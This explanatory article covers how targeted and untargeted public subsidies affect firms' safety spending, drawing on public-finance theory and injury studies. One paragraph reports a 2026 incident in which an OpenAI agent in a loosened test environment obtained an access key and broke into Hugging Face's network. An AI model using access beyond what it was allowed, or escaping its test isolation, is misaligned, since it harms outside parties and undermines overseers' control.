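# Targeted and untargeted public subsidies for firms' investment in safety

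## What safety subsidies are and how their effect is judged

A safety subsidy is public support meant to make a firm spend more on preventing harm, for example on guards for machines, better brakes for lorries, or tests for dangerous behaviour in an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release. A firm receives a targeted subsidy only for defined safety work or a defined safety result. An untargeted subsidy is money, tax relief or a cheap input, such as computing time below the market price, that the firm may use as it likes, including for safety. A targeted subsidy does not always increase safety spending more than an untargeted one, because a firm that receives a safety grant can move its own money from safety to other uses.

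### Why a firm may spend too little on safety

An accident at a firm usually harms other people too. Let *x* be the firm's spending on prevention, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* the total harm the accident would do to everyone. If the firm bears only a share *α* of the harm, it minimises its own expected costs, *x* + *αp(x)H*, by spending until one more pound on prevention would reduce its own expected loss by exactly one pound. That pound would reduce the total expected loss by 1/*α* pounds. Society's expected costs are *x* + *p(x)H*, and as long as each extra pound buys less safety than the one before, the *x* that minimises them is higher than the one the firm chooses.

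British cost figures for work injuries and illness allow a rough estimate of *α*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that work injuries and new work-related illness cost £24.6 billion in 2024/25. Individuals bore £14.5 billion of this, mostly HSE's valuation of lost life and quality of life. The government bore £5.4 billion, and employers bore £4.6 billion, about 19% of the total. With *α* at 0.19, a firm that considered only its own costs would stop investing in safety when another pound could still prevent a little over £5 of harm.

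That figure could be too high or too low. The employers' share for the year before was £4.3 billion, of which HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025) attributes £2.2 billion to sick pay and disrupted production and £1.6 billion to liability insurance premiums. Employers pay premiums whether or not an accident happens, so an accident adds to their insurance costs only to the extent that the insurer raises the next premium. For this reason, 19% overstates the incentive. On the other hand, the law requires some safety spending whether or not it saves the firm money, and workers may demand higher pay for dangerous jobs.

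*Adding Inequality to Injury*, a 2015 report by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, counts only the lost wages and medical costs of workplace injuries. Workers' compensation, the insurance that employers carry for injured staff, covers about 21% of these costs. Workers, their families and their private health insurers pay nearly 63%, and taxpayers pay the remaining 16%. Many employers pay lower premiums when they have fewer claims, which is supposed to give them a reason to prevent injuries. But the report notes that a firm can also keep its claims down by giving its most dangerous tasks to temporary staff, whose injuries count against the staffing agency's policy.

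A break-in in July 2026 shows the same split of costs in AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running two of its models in a test environment with reduced safety restrictions when one of the agents obtained an access key and entered the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to investigate, and used an open model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions and help contain the breach. Some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment. OpenAI would have had to pay for better isolation, but Hugging Face had to pay for the clean-up. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to work on new defences, and by the end of July OpenAI had not publicly agreed. OpenAI may still bear some of the cost,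 since *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 29 September that a public interest law group had sued the company. Hugging Face could at least identify the source of the harm, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private incentives to invest in safety are weaker where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Copying is a separate reason for low spending, and it applies to research more than to equipment. A machine guard protects the workers at one factory, but a research result can make every company's product safer, and once it is public, rivals can use it without paying. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe the resulting temptation to wait for somebody else to do the work, since each company bears the full cost of its own safety work but shares the benefit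 with everyone.

How much of AI safety this argument covers is debatable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to exploratory research, which costs a lot up front and spreads easily, but notes that much safety work consists of small improvements to established training methods. Competition also gives developers reason to fund some safety work themselves. A developer that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts, for example, would win customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reliable advantage, so Trout expects developers to neglect it. His evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, though this measures opinion rather than spending. Trout works for an AI insurer and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, but he also calls public research grants essential.

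The formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also gives a mixed answer. In it, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Accidents hurt the firms directly, while the provider gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Because the provider captures only part of the value of safety, it may invest less than would maximise the whole chain's profits. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more than is best for their joint profit. Tsoy's model leaves out the catastrophic risks that worry Trout, so the two accounts do not really conflict. Neither is based on observed safety budgets. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still described direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as lacking, and the case for underinvestment there is mostly inferred from theory and from other industries.

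A firm may want to invest in safety but be unable to raise the money, which economists call a financing constraint. This matters for the choice of subsidy because such a firm might spend even unconditional money on safety.

### The forms a subsidy can take

Between money with no conditions and payment for a proven result lie several intermediate forms.

| Form | What the firm gets | What it must do |
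|---|---|---|
| General tax relief | A lower tax bill | Nothing connected with safety |
| Loan | Money now, on easier terms than a bank would give | Repay it, and spend it on safety only if the lender makes that a term |
| Earmarked lump sum | A fixed grant | Spend the grant on safety; its own safety budget stays its own affair |
| Matching grant | A set share of each unit of safety spending, often up to a ceiling | Pay the rest itself |
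| Tax credit | A tax cut worth a set share of eligible spending | Spend first and claim later; a firm that owes no tax gains nothing unless the state pays the credit in cash |
| Threshold-conditioned subsidy | Support of any kind, all or nothing | Reach a stated level of safety or of safety spending |
| Milestone payment | A sum promised in advance | Deliver a verified safety result, by whatever method |

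A matching grant or a tax credit makes the next unit of safety cheaper for the firm, but a lump sum does not. The forms also differ in who bears the loss if the work fails. With a research grant, the government pays even if the research leads nowhere. With a milestone payment, the firm carries that risk and needs enough money of its own to reach the milestone. These two approaches are commonly called "push" funding, which pays for inputs such as research hours, and "pull" funding, which pays for outputs. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024) uses these terms and proposes milestone payments for generative AI.

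The subsidies in the first and last rows of the table are easy to classify as targeted or untargeted, but those in between are harder. Suppose a government gives cheap computing time to any developer whose model passes a safety test. The developer has to do something for safety to qualify, but may then use the computing time to build a stronger model with no thought of safety. This is a threshold-conditioned subsidy, targeted in how the firm earns it but untargeted in how the firm spends it. Without the test, it would be general support. Rehse and colleagues classify several European Union programmes as general support, including the "AI Factories", which may widen access to computing power, data and talent but do not focus on safety.

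### Three questions about the effect

A safety subsidy's effect can be judged by asking whether safety spending rose, whether the subsidy caused the rise, and whether accidents fell. People who defend or attack a programme often answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another.

Suppose a firm spent £80,000 on safety last year and planned to spend £100,000 this year. The government then gives it £50,000 earmarked for safety, and the firm spends £110,000 in total. Its accounts will show a rise of £30,000, but it would have spent £100,000 without the grant, so the grant caused only £10,000 of the rise. The £100,000 is the counterfactual, which is what the firm would have spent without the subsidy if everything else had been the same. The £10,000 is the additionality, which is the safety spending that would not have happened without the subsidy.

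Dividing the additional spending by the public cost gives the additionality ratio:

additionality ratio = (total safety spending with the subsidy − total safety spending without it) ÷ public cost

In this example the ratio is 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.2. The firm spent £60,000 of its own money instead of the £100,000 it had planned, and economists call this £40,000 reduction displacement, or crowding out. A ratio of 0 means full displacement, with public money replacing the firm's money pound for pound, while 1 means no displacement and anything above 1 means the firm spent more of its own money than planned. Comparing this year's spending with last year's, instead of with the firm's plans, would have given a ratio of 0.6, three times too high.

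Data on firms' safety spending can't show whether a subsidy reduces accidents. A grant can lead a firm to spend more on equipment that prevents no accidents. A grant that comes with advice can also reduce accidents without raising total spending, if the firm moves money to better uses. Wurzelbacher and colleagues (2014), in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, studied an Ohio programme in which a workers' compensation insurer matched employers' spending on safety equipment. Among the affected employees of 468 employers, the rate of compensation claims fell by 66% after the equipment was installed. This doesn't show whether the employers would have bought the equipment without the subsidy. Claims are also an indirect measure of accidents, since many injuries never lead to one. OSHA cites several studies in which fewer than 40% of eligible workers applied for any compensation.

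### Finding the counterfactual

Nobody can observe the same firm in the same year both with and without a grant, so an evaluator has to compare firms that received grants with other firms. Firms that never applied are a poor comparison. A firm that applies for a safety grant may already have planned the purchase, or it may have a manager who cares about safety or someone with time to fill in forms. Any of these could raise its safety spending without the grant. The bias can also run the other way if the firms that apply are in trouble.

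Voluntary schemes have the same difficulty. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) reports that OSHA had supported injury prevention programmes by citing a 41% fall in the lost-day injury rate, from 31.5 to 18.7 per 100 full-time workers, after the US Department of Defense introduced voluntary protection programmes. The fall may well be real, but the participants chose to join, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the programme's effect from the effect of the resolve that led them to do so.

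Another error arises because firms tend to look for help after a bad year, which is partly bad luck. Suppose 1,000 identical firms average two accidents a year each, and chance alone decides the count in any particular year. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, about 53 of the firms will have five or more accidents in a given year, with an average of 5.4. The next year, those 53 firms will average two again, a fall of 63% without any change in safety. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could inflate a result such as Ohio's if employers applied after a run of claims. Wurzelbacher and colleagues controlled for time trends, but that removes a drift common to all employers, not the recovery of those that had just been unlucky.

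Randomisation corrects more sources of bias than other methods. If a programme has more eligible applicants than money and draws the winners by lot, winners and losers will on average have the same motives, plans and recent bad luck. Both groups' accident rates will tend to return to normal in the same way, so the difference between them measures the grant's effect. A lottery needs a good number of applicants, and its result holds for firms that apply, which may differ from the rest of the industry.

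Many funders refuse to award grants by lottery but do score applications and fund those above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 70 points, a firm with 71 and a firm with 69 probably differ in little except the grant, so an evaluator can compare firms just above and just below it. This comparison avoids selection bias near the cut-off, provided that officials do not raise the scores of firms they favour. It does not measure the grant's effect on the highest-scoring applicants, which may be the firms that would have invested anyway.

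If subsidies were allocated neither by lottery nor by an eligibility cutoff, the evaluator can match each subsidised firm with an unsubsidised one of the same size and industry and with a similar accident record. Matching on several years of accidents, including the bad year, removes much of the bias from regression to the mean. But matching can only balance characteristics that are in the data, which rarely include the reason one firm applied for a subsidy and a similar firm did not.

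All three designs assume that the subsidy does not affect the comparison firms. This is reasonable for a machine guard but often not for safety research, because rivals that copy a subsidised result also become safer. The gap between the groups then understates the subsidy's effect. This problem is acute for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are also too few of them for a lottery or a cut-off score to yield two groups worth comparing.

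## How each kind of subsidy changes a firm's budget

When an evaluation has too few firms to compare, a forecast of a subsidy's effect has to rest on theory. Economists worked out most of that theory around 1970 for states and cities that receive grants from central government. James Wilde analysed the design of such grants in 1971, and Gramlich and Galper (1973) built on his work in *State and Local Fiscal Behavior and Federal Grant Policy* to estimate how American states and cities used federal money. The same reasoning applies to firms, because they also have to divide a limited budget between what the government wants and everything else.

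### One firm and four subsidies

Suppose a firm has £100 to spend, *s* on safety and *x* on everything else, and its managers rank the possible combinations by the score *s*^0.1 × *x*^0.9, which economists call utility. The score is highest when an extra pound would raise it equally in either use. An extra pound raises the score in proportion to 0.1/*s* if spent on safety and 0.9/*x* if spent on anything else, and these are equal when *x* is nine times *s*. The firm therefore spends £10 on safety and £90 on everything else.

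If the state gives the firm £10 without conditions, the firm has £110, keeps its one-to-nine split, and spends £11 on safety. This is the cash effect, which economists call the income effect. A richer firm buys a little more of everything. Safety spending rises by £1 at a public cost of £10, so the additionality ratio is 0.1.

An earmarked lump sum of £10 has the same result. The firm can still spend £11 on safety and £99 on the rest, as it prefers. It spends the state's £10 on safety as required, adds £1 of its own, and moves the other £9 of its old safety budget elsewhere. Dahlby (2009) explains in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds and the Flypaper Effect* that the traditional theory treats general and earmarked lump sums as equivalent because both have only a cash effect.

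Under a 50% matching grant, the firm pays only 50p for each pound of safety. It spends £10 of its own money on safety, the state adds £10, and the firm has £90 left for everything else. Safety spending rises by £10, the same amount as the subsidy, so the ratio is 1. If the state had given the £10 as cash, safety spending would have risen by £1, so the other £9 comes from the lower price. This is called the price effect, or substitution effect. The firm can't take the state's money and withdraw its own, because the state adds a pound only when the firm spends one.

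With a threshold-conditioned subsidy, the state pays the £10 only if the firm's safety spending reaches a stated level. A firm that refuses still spends £10 on safety and £90 on everything else, for a score of 72.2. It will accept a threshold of £30, which leaves £80 for everything else and raises its score to 72.5, but not £31, which lowers its score to 71.9. The state can therefore secure any level of safety spending up to about £30. At £30, the firm adds £10 of its own money to what it spent before, and the ratio is 2.

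| Subsidy of £10 | Safety spending | Everything else | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10 | £90 | – |
| Untargeted grant | £11 | £99 | 0.1 |
| Earmarked lump sum | £11 | £99 | 0.1 |
| 50% matching grant | £20 | £90 | 1 |
| Threshold at £30 | £30 | £80 | 2 |

The £30 threshold buys more safety than the matching grant because it leaves the firm with less of the subsidy's value. The matching grant makes the firm as well off as a cash gift of about £7 would. The £30 threshold leaves it only about 40p better off than if it had refused, and nearly all the rest of the subsidy's value to the firm goes into buying more safety than the firm wanted. A threshold of £20 would give exactly the same result as the matching grant.

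### When the conditions bind

An earmark changes the firm's behaviour only when the grant is larger than what the firm would spend on safety if it received the same amount as cash. In the example, this happens when the grant exceeds about £11. With £20 in cash, the firm would spend £12 on safety. If the £20 is earmarked, the firm has to spend all of it on safety and can withdraw only the £10 of its own money that it was already spending. Safety spending therefore rises by £10, and the ratio of extra safety spending to the grant is 0.5. With an earmarked £30, the ratio is 0.67.

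Earmarks are therefore most useful for work that a firm would hardly do otherwise. If a firm spends £1 on a certain kind of test, a £10 grant for that test alone must raise spending on it by at least £9. But the firm may cut its other safety work, so total safety spending may rise by much less. Shah (2006), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Intergovernmental Fiscal Transfers*, found that cities in the Canadian province of Alberta diverted part of their provincial grants for public transport to other services, but did not divert similar grants for road improvements.

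A ceiling can likewise stop a matching grant from lowering the price of extra safety. Suppose the state matches the firm's spending pound for pound, up to £5. The firm was already spending £10 on safety, so it collects the full £5 on spending it had already planned. Each further pound of safety costs it a full pound, so the grant affects its spending only by giving it more cash. The firm spends £10.50 on safety, £0.50 more than before, so the ratio is 0.1, the same as for an untargeted grant.

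Paying only for spending above the old level has the opposite effect. If the state pays half of the firm's safety spending beyond the first £10, safety spending rises to £19 at a public cost of £4.50, a ratio of 2. Gramlich and Galper make the general point that a capped grant confined to additional spending can achieve more than an unlimited match. The difficulty, as in setting the base for a tax credit, is that the state has to know what the firm would have spent without the grant. A simpler version is an earmarked grant with a maintenance-of-effort rule, which requires the firm to keep its own safety spending at £10. Total safety spending is then £20, as it would be under a threshold of £20.

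The name of a grant is therefore a poor guide to its effect. An earmark or a capped match may act as cash, and an earmark with the right rule may act as a threshold. In *A Method for Estimating the Effect of a Subsidy*, McGuire argued that a grant's effect on a recipient's budget cannot be determined from its legal terms, and developed a statistical method for inferring it from recipients' behavior.

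### How strongly the firm responds to price

The matching grant's ratio is exactly 1 because the utility function in the example keeps the firm's own contribution to safety at £10 whatever the price. Halving the price therefore doubles the amount of safety. The price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, is 1 in this example. If it were instead constant at *ε*, a 50% match would raise safety from £10 to £10 × 2^*ε*.

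| Price elasticity | Safety spending | Paid by the state | Paid by the firm | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | £14.10 | £7.10 | £7.10 | 0.6 |
| 1 | £20.00 | £10.00 | £10.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | £28.30 | £14.10 | £14.10 | 1.3 |
| 2 | £40.00 | £20.00 | £20.00 | 1.5 |

For a match that covers a share *m* of the cost, the ratio is (1 − (1 − *m*)^*ε*) ÷ *m*. The ratio is close to the elasticity when the match is small, and equals 1 at any match rate if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the firm spends less of its own money on safety than it did before the subsidy. A firm that spends exactly what a regulation requires, and sees no use in spending more, would have an elasticity near 0, so the state would pay half of a bill that the firm had to pay anyway.

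The elasticity depends on how quickly extra safety spending becomes less useful. For example, a firm like the one in the first section's model, which minimises its own expected costs, might halve its expected losses from accidents by doubling its safety spending. If those losses are £100/*s*, where *s* is its safety spending in pounds, the firm minimises *s* + 100/*s* and again spends £10 without a subsidy. Its elasticity is 0.5, so a 50% match raises its spending only to £14.10.

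Such a firm also has no cash effect if it can borrow whenever an investment pays for itself. It has already bought all the safety worth buying from its own point of view, and another £10 in the bank doesn't change which safety measures pay. An untargeted grant and an earmarked £10 therefore both have a ratio of 0. A threshold still works, because the firm will accept £10 in return for any level of safety that raises its expected costs by less than £10. This takes it up to about £26, a ratio of 1.6.

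The subsidies therefore rank the same for both firms, but the size of each effect differs. Firms with a financing constraint may respond more to cash than either of these firms. Real firms do not seem to fit the free-borrowing model well. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) found that eleven firms with money from lawsuits behaved in ways broadly inconsistent with that model.

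### Whether earmarked money sticks

The prediction that firms undo earmarks follows from the assumption that they treat all money alike, whatever its source. A great deal of evidence contradicts this assumption, though most of it concerns governments rather than firms. In 1835 the US government had paid off its debt and decided to distribute its surplus to the states. Senator Henry Clay predicted that the states would spend the money on public improvements. Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, point out that, according to simple theory, a state should instead treat a grant like an equal rise in its residents' incomes. For most states, that means spending 5% to 10% of the grant and letting taxpayers keep the rest. The usual reference for this equivalence is Bradford and Oates (1971), *The Analysis of Revenue Sharing*.

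In the studies that Inman (2008) reviews in *The Flypaper Effect*, another dollar of grant money raises state and city spending by 30 cents to a full dollar, compared with 2 to 5 cents for another dollar of residents' income. The economist Arthur Okun named this difference the flypaper effect because grant money seems to stick where it lands.

Most of these studies compare a grant to the government with income to its citizens. For a safety subsidy, it is more useful to compare an earmarked grant with an unconditional one to the same recipient. Gramlich and Galper estimated the effects of both on American states and localities between 1954 and 1972. In the long run, a dollar of unconditional aid raised spending by 43 cents, while a dollar of earmarked aid that needed no matching raised it by 80 cents. This contradicts the claim that the two are equivalent. They also found no price effect from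 unlimited matching grants, which contradicts the theory's preference for matching. They suggest that the earmarked grants may have had strict maintenance-of-effort rules, or may have paid for programmes that the states had not run before. In either case the earmarks would have been binding, and the larger effect of earmarked aid would be consistent with the theory.

Food benefits provide a cleaner test. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives poor households money that they can spend only on food. Many of them already spend more than that on food, so the benefit should act as cash. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found from a retailer's detailed records that 50 to 60 cents of each benefit dollar went to additional food, even among households for which the benefit was equivalent to cash. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How do American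 families spend food benefits?*, a monthly benefit of $200 raises grocery spending by a little over $100, while the same sum in cash might raise it by $20. If a similar share of an earmarked safety grant went to additional safety spending, the £10 in the example would raise that spending to about £15 instead of £11, and the ratio would be 0.5.

Some of the measured flypaper effect is probably due to selection bias, which also affects evaluations of firms. Inman describes Brian Knight's work on highway grants, where the states that most wanted roads were also the most likely to get the money. In a simple comparison, each grant dollar appeared to add a full dollar of road spending. After correcting for the states' own demand, Knight could reject that figure, but not a smaller effect. Researchers can also find a spurious flypaper effect if they misread the grant rules. *The Effects of Grants-in-Aid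 on State and Local Expenditures* modelled the actual federal formula for a US welfare programme and found that the effect no longer appeared to hold. Inman thinks these corrections do not remove the effect in general.

A grant's effect on spending can also fade over time. Nora Gordon's study of federal aid to American schools, which Inman summarises, found that in the first year, school districts spent all of an increase in aid. Three years later they had returned most of it to voters through lower local taxes. An evaluation that covered only the first year of a safety grant could likewise report an increase in spending that the firm was about to reverse. Other grants, including national aid to Swedish municipalities, had lasting effects.

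### What could make money stick inside a firm

The mechanisms described in the research on governments and households could plausibly operate in a company, and Hines and Thaler also review studies that find similar behaviour in firms. However, none of this evidence concerns safety budgets.

The most obvious is the departmental budget. If the board fixes the safety department's budget in January and the grant arrives in June, the department keeps its full allocation and gets the grant as well, at least until the next January. If the finance director already knows about the grant when setting the budget, the £9 is likely to go elsewhere. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, observed this difference among employees with workplace pensions. At first the employer decided how to invest its own contributions, and employees ignored that decision when they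 invested theirs. After a rule change, employees chose both together and treated them as one sum, and the overall mix of investments changed sharply.

A firm's size and internal politics may also affect how much of a grant it adds to its safety spending. Inman describes research on New York school districts in which those with more than 20,000 students spent all of their additional aid, while smaller ones treated it much like residents' income. He attributes the difference to voters having less control over officials in large governments. A large company has a similar problem if its safety managers want bigger budgets and its directors do not follow every grant. In a company with ten employees, the owner knows about every grant and can quickly offset it by cutting the company's own safety spending.

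A grant is harder to divert to other uses when the firm spends it on hiring. A firm that uses a grant to employ three safety engineers can still reduce its other safety spending, but the engineers will find hazards and ask for money to fix them. Dismissing them when the grant ends also costs money. A grant for equipment creates no such pressure to spend after the purchase.

Monitoring a subsidy can stop officials from taking the money, but it doesn't show whether a firm has cut its own safety spending. Inman reports that in Uganda only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid for schools at first reached the schools. After the government published the amounts and village councils began to monitor them, 85 cents did. But an auditor who follows the state's £10 through the example firm's accounts will find every penny spent on safety and miss the £9 that the firm withdrew. To find that,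 the auditor has to compare the firm's total safety spending with what it would have spent without the subsidy.

Expensive finance could also produce a flypaper effect. Dahlby argues that a grant lets a government lower its taxes, which reduces the harm done by raising the next dollar and so makes public services cheaper at the margin. He calculates that this would explain flypaper effects of the observed size if raising a dollar in tax costs residents about $1.50. Similarly, a firm whose borrowing costs rise with each loan can use a grant to avoid its most expensive loan, so safety projects that were unprofitable before may become profitable. Unconditional cash would do this just as well as an earmarked grant.

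### What a threshold requires

The threshold's ratio of 2 depends on the state observing the firm's total spending on safety, including the firm's own money, and distinguishing safety work from ordinary engineering. The state may not be able to do either. A firm that wants to spend only £11 on safety could relabel £19 of ordinary engineering as safety work, report £30, and collect the subsidy. The threshold would then have the same effect as cash.

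The state must also know roughly what the firm will accept. If it asks for £31, the firm refuses, the state keeps its money, and safety stays at £10. If it asks for £25, the firm accepts, and safety is only £5 below the most the firm would have agreed to. If the state is unsure of the limit, it should therefore set the threshold well below its best guess.

Setting one threshold for many firms is harder still. Suppose another firm with £100 values safety half as much and spends £5 on it. It would accept a threshold of no more than about £22 in return for the £10, so it would turn down the subsidy if the threshold were £30. Both firms would accept a threshold of £22, with ratios of 1.2 for the first and 1.7 for the second. But a firm that already spent £25 on safety would meet that threshold without changing anything. It would treat the £10 as cash and raise its safety spending to £27.50, a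 ratio of 0.25.

The calculation assumes that the state makes one offer and keeps to it. A firm that expects the state to pay eventually, perhaps because the state has no other firm to turn to, can refuse £30 and wait for a lower threshold. The example also leaves out rivals. If a developer would lose customers to a competitor by moving £10 from product work to safety, its limit will be below £30.

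## What firms do with general support, windfalls and public loans

A government that gives a firm money without conditions doesn't have to set a threshold or check the firm's accounts, but the firm alone decides how much to spend on safety. Safety spending rises by more than the small cash effect only if the firm already wants to do more safety work and can't pay for it.

Suppose a machine guard costs £10,000 and would save a factory £3,000 a year in accident costs for five years. If the factory can borrow at 9%, those savings are worth about £11,700 today, so it buys the guard. If the lowest rate it can get is 20%, the savings are worth about £9,000, so it doesn't. A cash grant large enough that the factory no longer had to borrow at 20% would make the guard worth buying, even if the government didn't intend the grant to improve safety.

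Now suppose that the guard saves everyone combined £3,000 a year, and that the factory bears 19% of the harm, the share that British employers bear. The factory saves £570 a year, or £2,850 over the five years. It would not buy the guard even with an interest-free loan, although the guard is worth more to society than it costs. Relieving a financing constraint only helps a firm buy safety measures that already save it more than they cost.

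In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) argue that a firm short of cash is especially likely to cut safety measures, because their benefits arrive slowly. Serious accidents are rare, so a manager can seldom show investors what a year of prevention saved. Much of the cost is working time, for training, for safety committees, or for keeping a faulty machine switched off until someone repairs it. Safety staff repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to safety.

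### A tax windfall and injury rates

Companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries instead. They linked official injury records for 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was 22 percentage points higher, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences between workplaces can't explain this result, but a change over time, such as worsening management, could. The same comparison showed no measurable link between injuries and a company's cash flow or cash holdings, although the theory predicts one.

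A tax holiday in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 provided a better test. It let companies bring home foreign profits at a one-off tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought home $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces whose owners had foreign profits with similar workplaces whose owners had none, for two years before and after the holiday. Injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically before it. Afterwards, injuries per hour worked fell by about 2.4% at the workplaces with the windfall, relative to the others. Cohn and Wardlaw report 8.7% because they scale the result up to a windfall of 14.6% of a company's assets, more than three times what they estimate the holiday provided.

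The fall was larger in companies with more debt, as one would expect if those companies had been short of money. The evidence for the fall was weaker, because one of Cohn and Wardlaw's two statistical models no longer showed a significant average effect when they matched workplaces only within the same industry.

The same pattern appeared in two other cash shocks. Injuries rose at companies that had a lot of debt to repay in 2008, when banks had almost stopped lending, but injury trends at those companies had already differed from those elsewhere. Injuries fell at the non-oil businesses of oil producers when the oil price rose, but this result is based on only 150 workplaces and 19 companies. The tax holiday is therefore the strongest of the three tests. But the shocks hit largely different companies, and it would be a coincidence if unrelated errors had pushed all three results in the same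 direction.

The effect is small for the money involved. The average company in Cohn and Wardlaw's data had assets of about $3.6 billion and, at the average injury rate, about 700 injuries a year. For such a company, the windfall they estimate would have been about $145 million, and a 2.4% fall in injuries would have prevented about 17 a year. Unless preventing an injury is extraordinarily expensive, companies must have used nearly all of the money for other things. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate, very roughly, that an injury costs the company about $99,000, so preventing 17 would have saved it less than $2 million a year.

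Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a study by Filer and Golbe that seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Debt might also push a firm to run more efficiently, which could make it safer.

### Airline profits and accidents

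Airlines are useful for studying this question because their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that among 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, lower profits were associated with more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly among smaller carriers. A financing constraint would produce this pattern if smaller carriers found it harder to borrow through a bad year. But bad management might also cause both low profits and more accidents, in which case a subsidy would not make the airline safer.

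The evidence on airline debt is weaker. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) shows that more debt could in theory make an airline either safer or more dangerous. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the paper found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only among carriers whose debts exceeded their assets. If that is right, general support would affect safety most at airlines close to failure and barely at all at healthy ones.

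A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Madsen of Brigham Young University, complicates even that conclusion. According to a university news report, accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit target, and each 10% deviation from the target in either direction went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen does not think that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target, but an airline just short of one has the most to gain from small savings. A subsidy that lifted a failing airline to just below its target could therefore make it less safe, at least for a time.

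### When higher output causes more injuries

Rising profits usually mean that a firm is selling more or charging more, and this can make safety more expensive. An hour of training costs a mine an hour of digging, and that hour is worth more when the price of metal is high. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, express this in a short model. Accidents *A* depend on output *q*, on training *T*, which takes time from production, and on safety equipment *E*. When the price *p* of the metal rises, accidents change by

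d*A*/d*p* = (∂*A*/∂*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*T*)(d*T*/d*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*E*)(d*E*/d*p*)

In the model, a higher price leads the mine to dig more, which is dangerous in itself and leaves less time for training. The higher price also makes the mine a safer borrower, so it can afford more safety equipment. The model does not determine whether the mine becomes safer or more dangerous overall.

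Charles and colleagues combined the world prices of 16 metals with the injury records of American mines from 1983 to 2016. A single mine can hardly affect the world price of gold, so price changes come close to a natural experiment. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5% in the next quarter, and inspectors found about 1.3% more violations of safety rules. New workers accounted for part of the rise in injuries, but injuries also increased among workers with more than six months at the mine.

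They then looked at the effect of extra cash that did not come from a higher price for the mine's own metal. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price gives it more money to spend at the gold mine without making the gold more valuable. When the average price of the metals from a company's other mines rose by 10%, injuries at the mine fell by about 0.2%. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce had no effect.

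The two figures show that the output and cash effects work in opposite directions, but not that the output effect is seven times as strong, because they don't measure the same amount of money. When a mine's own metal became more expensive, injuries rose about twice as much if the mine belonged to a company with several mines, and so had another source of cash, as they did if it was the company's only mine. A mine on its own needed the cash more, so the cash probably offset part of the danger from higher output.

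A flat payment resembles the profit from another mine, because it brings in cash without making the next tonne more valuable. A payment for each tonne produced, or a cheap input such as electricity, makes extra production more profitable, as a higher price would. If other industries respond as metal mines do, per-unit payments and input subsidies could increase injuries even while they relieve a shortage of cash. Cheap computing time for AI developers is an input subsidy. But mining becomes more dangerous as it goes deeper, and in other industries the danger may rise less steeply with output.

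### Tax cuts and faster write-offs

Corporate tax cuts are probably the most common untargeted subsidy. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) uses 13 increases and 20 cuts in American state corporate taxes between 2002 and 2011 to study their effect on injury rates. After a tax increase, injury rates rose by 6% relative to those in states that had not changed their tax. The rise was 9.4% in a stricter comparison between neighbouring counties across a state border. Tax cuts led to no comparable fall in injury rates.

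The average cut was about one percentage point, which would have saved a company with $10 million of taxable profit in the state roughly $105,000 a year. The average tax increase was even smaller, at 0.8 points, but had a detectable effect on injury rates, so the size of the cuts may not be why they had none. Companies may cut safety spending when taxes rise because few people notice, but have no particular reason to raise it when taxes fall. Tax increases had a larger effect in industries where workers had little bargaining power and in companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts. The second finding fits the airline evidence that safety suffers when a small saving determines whether a firm reaches its target.

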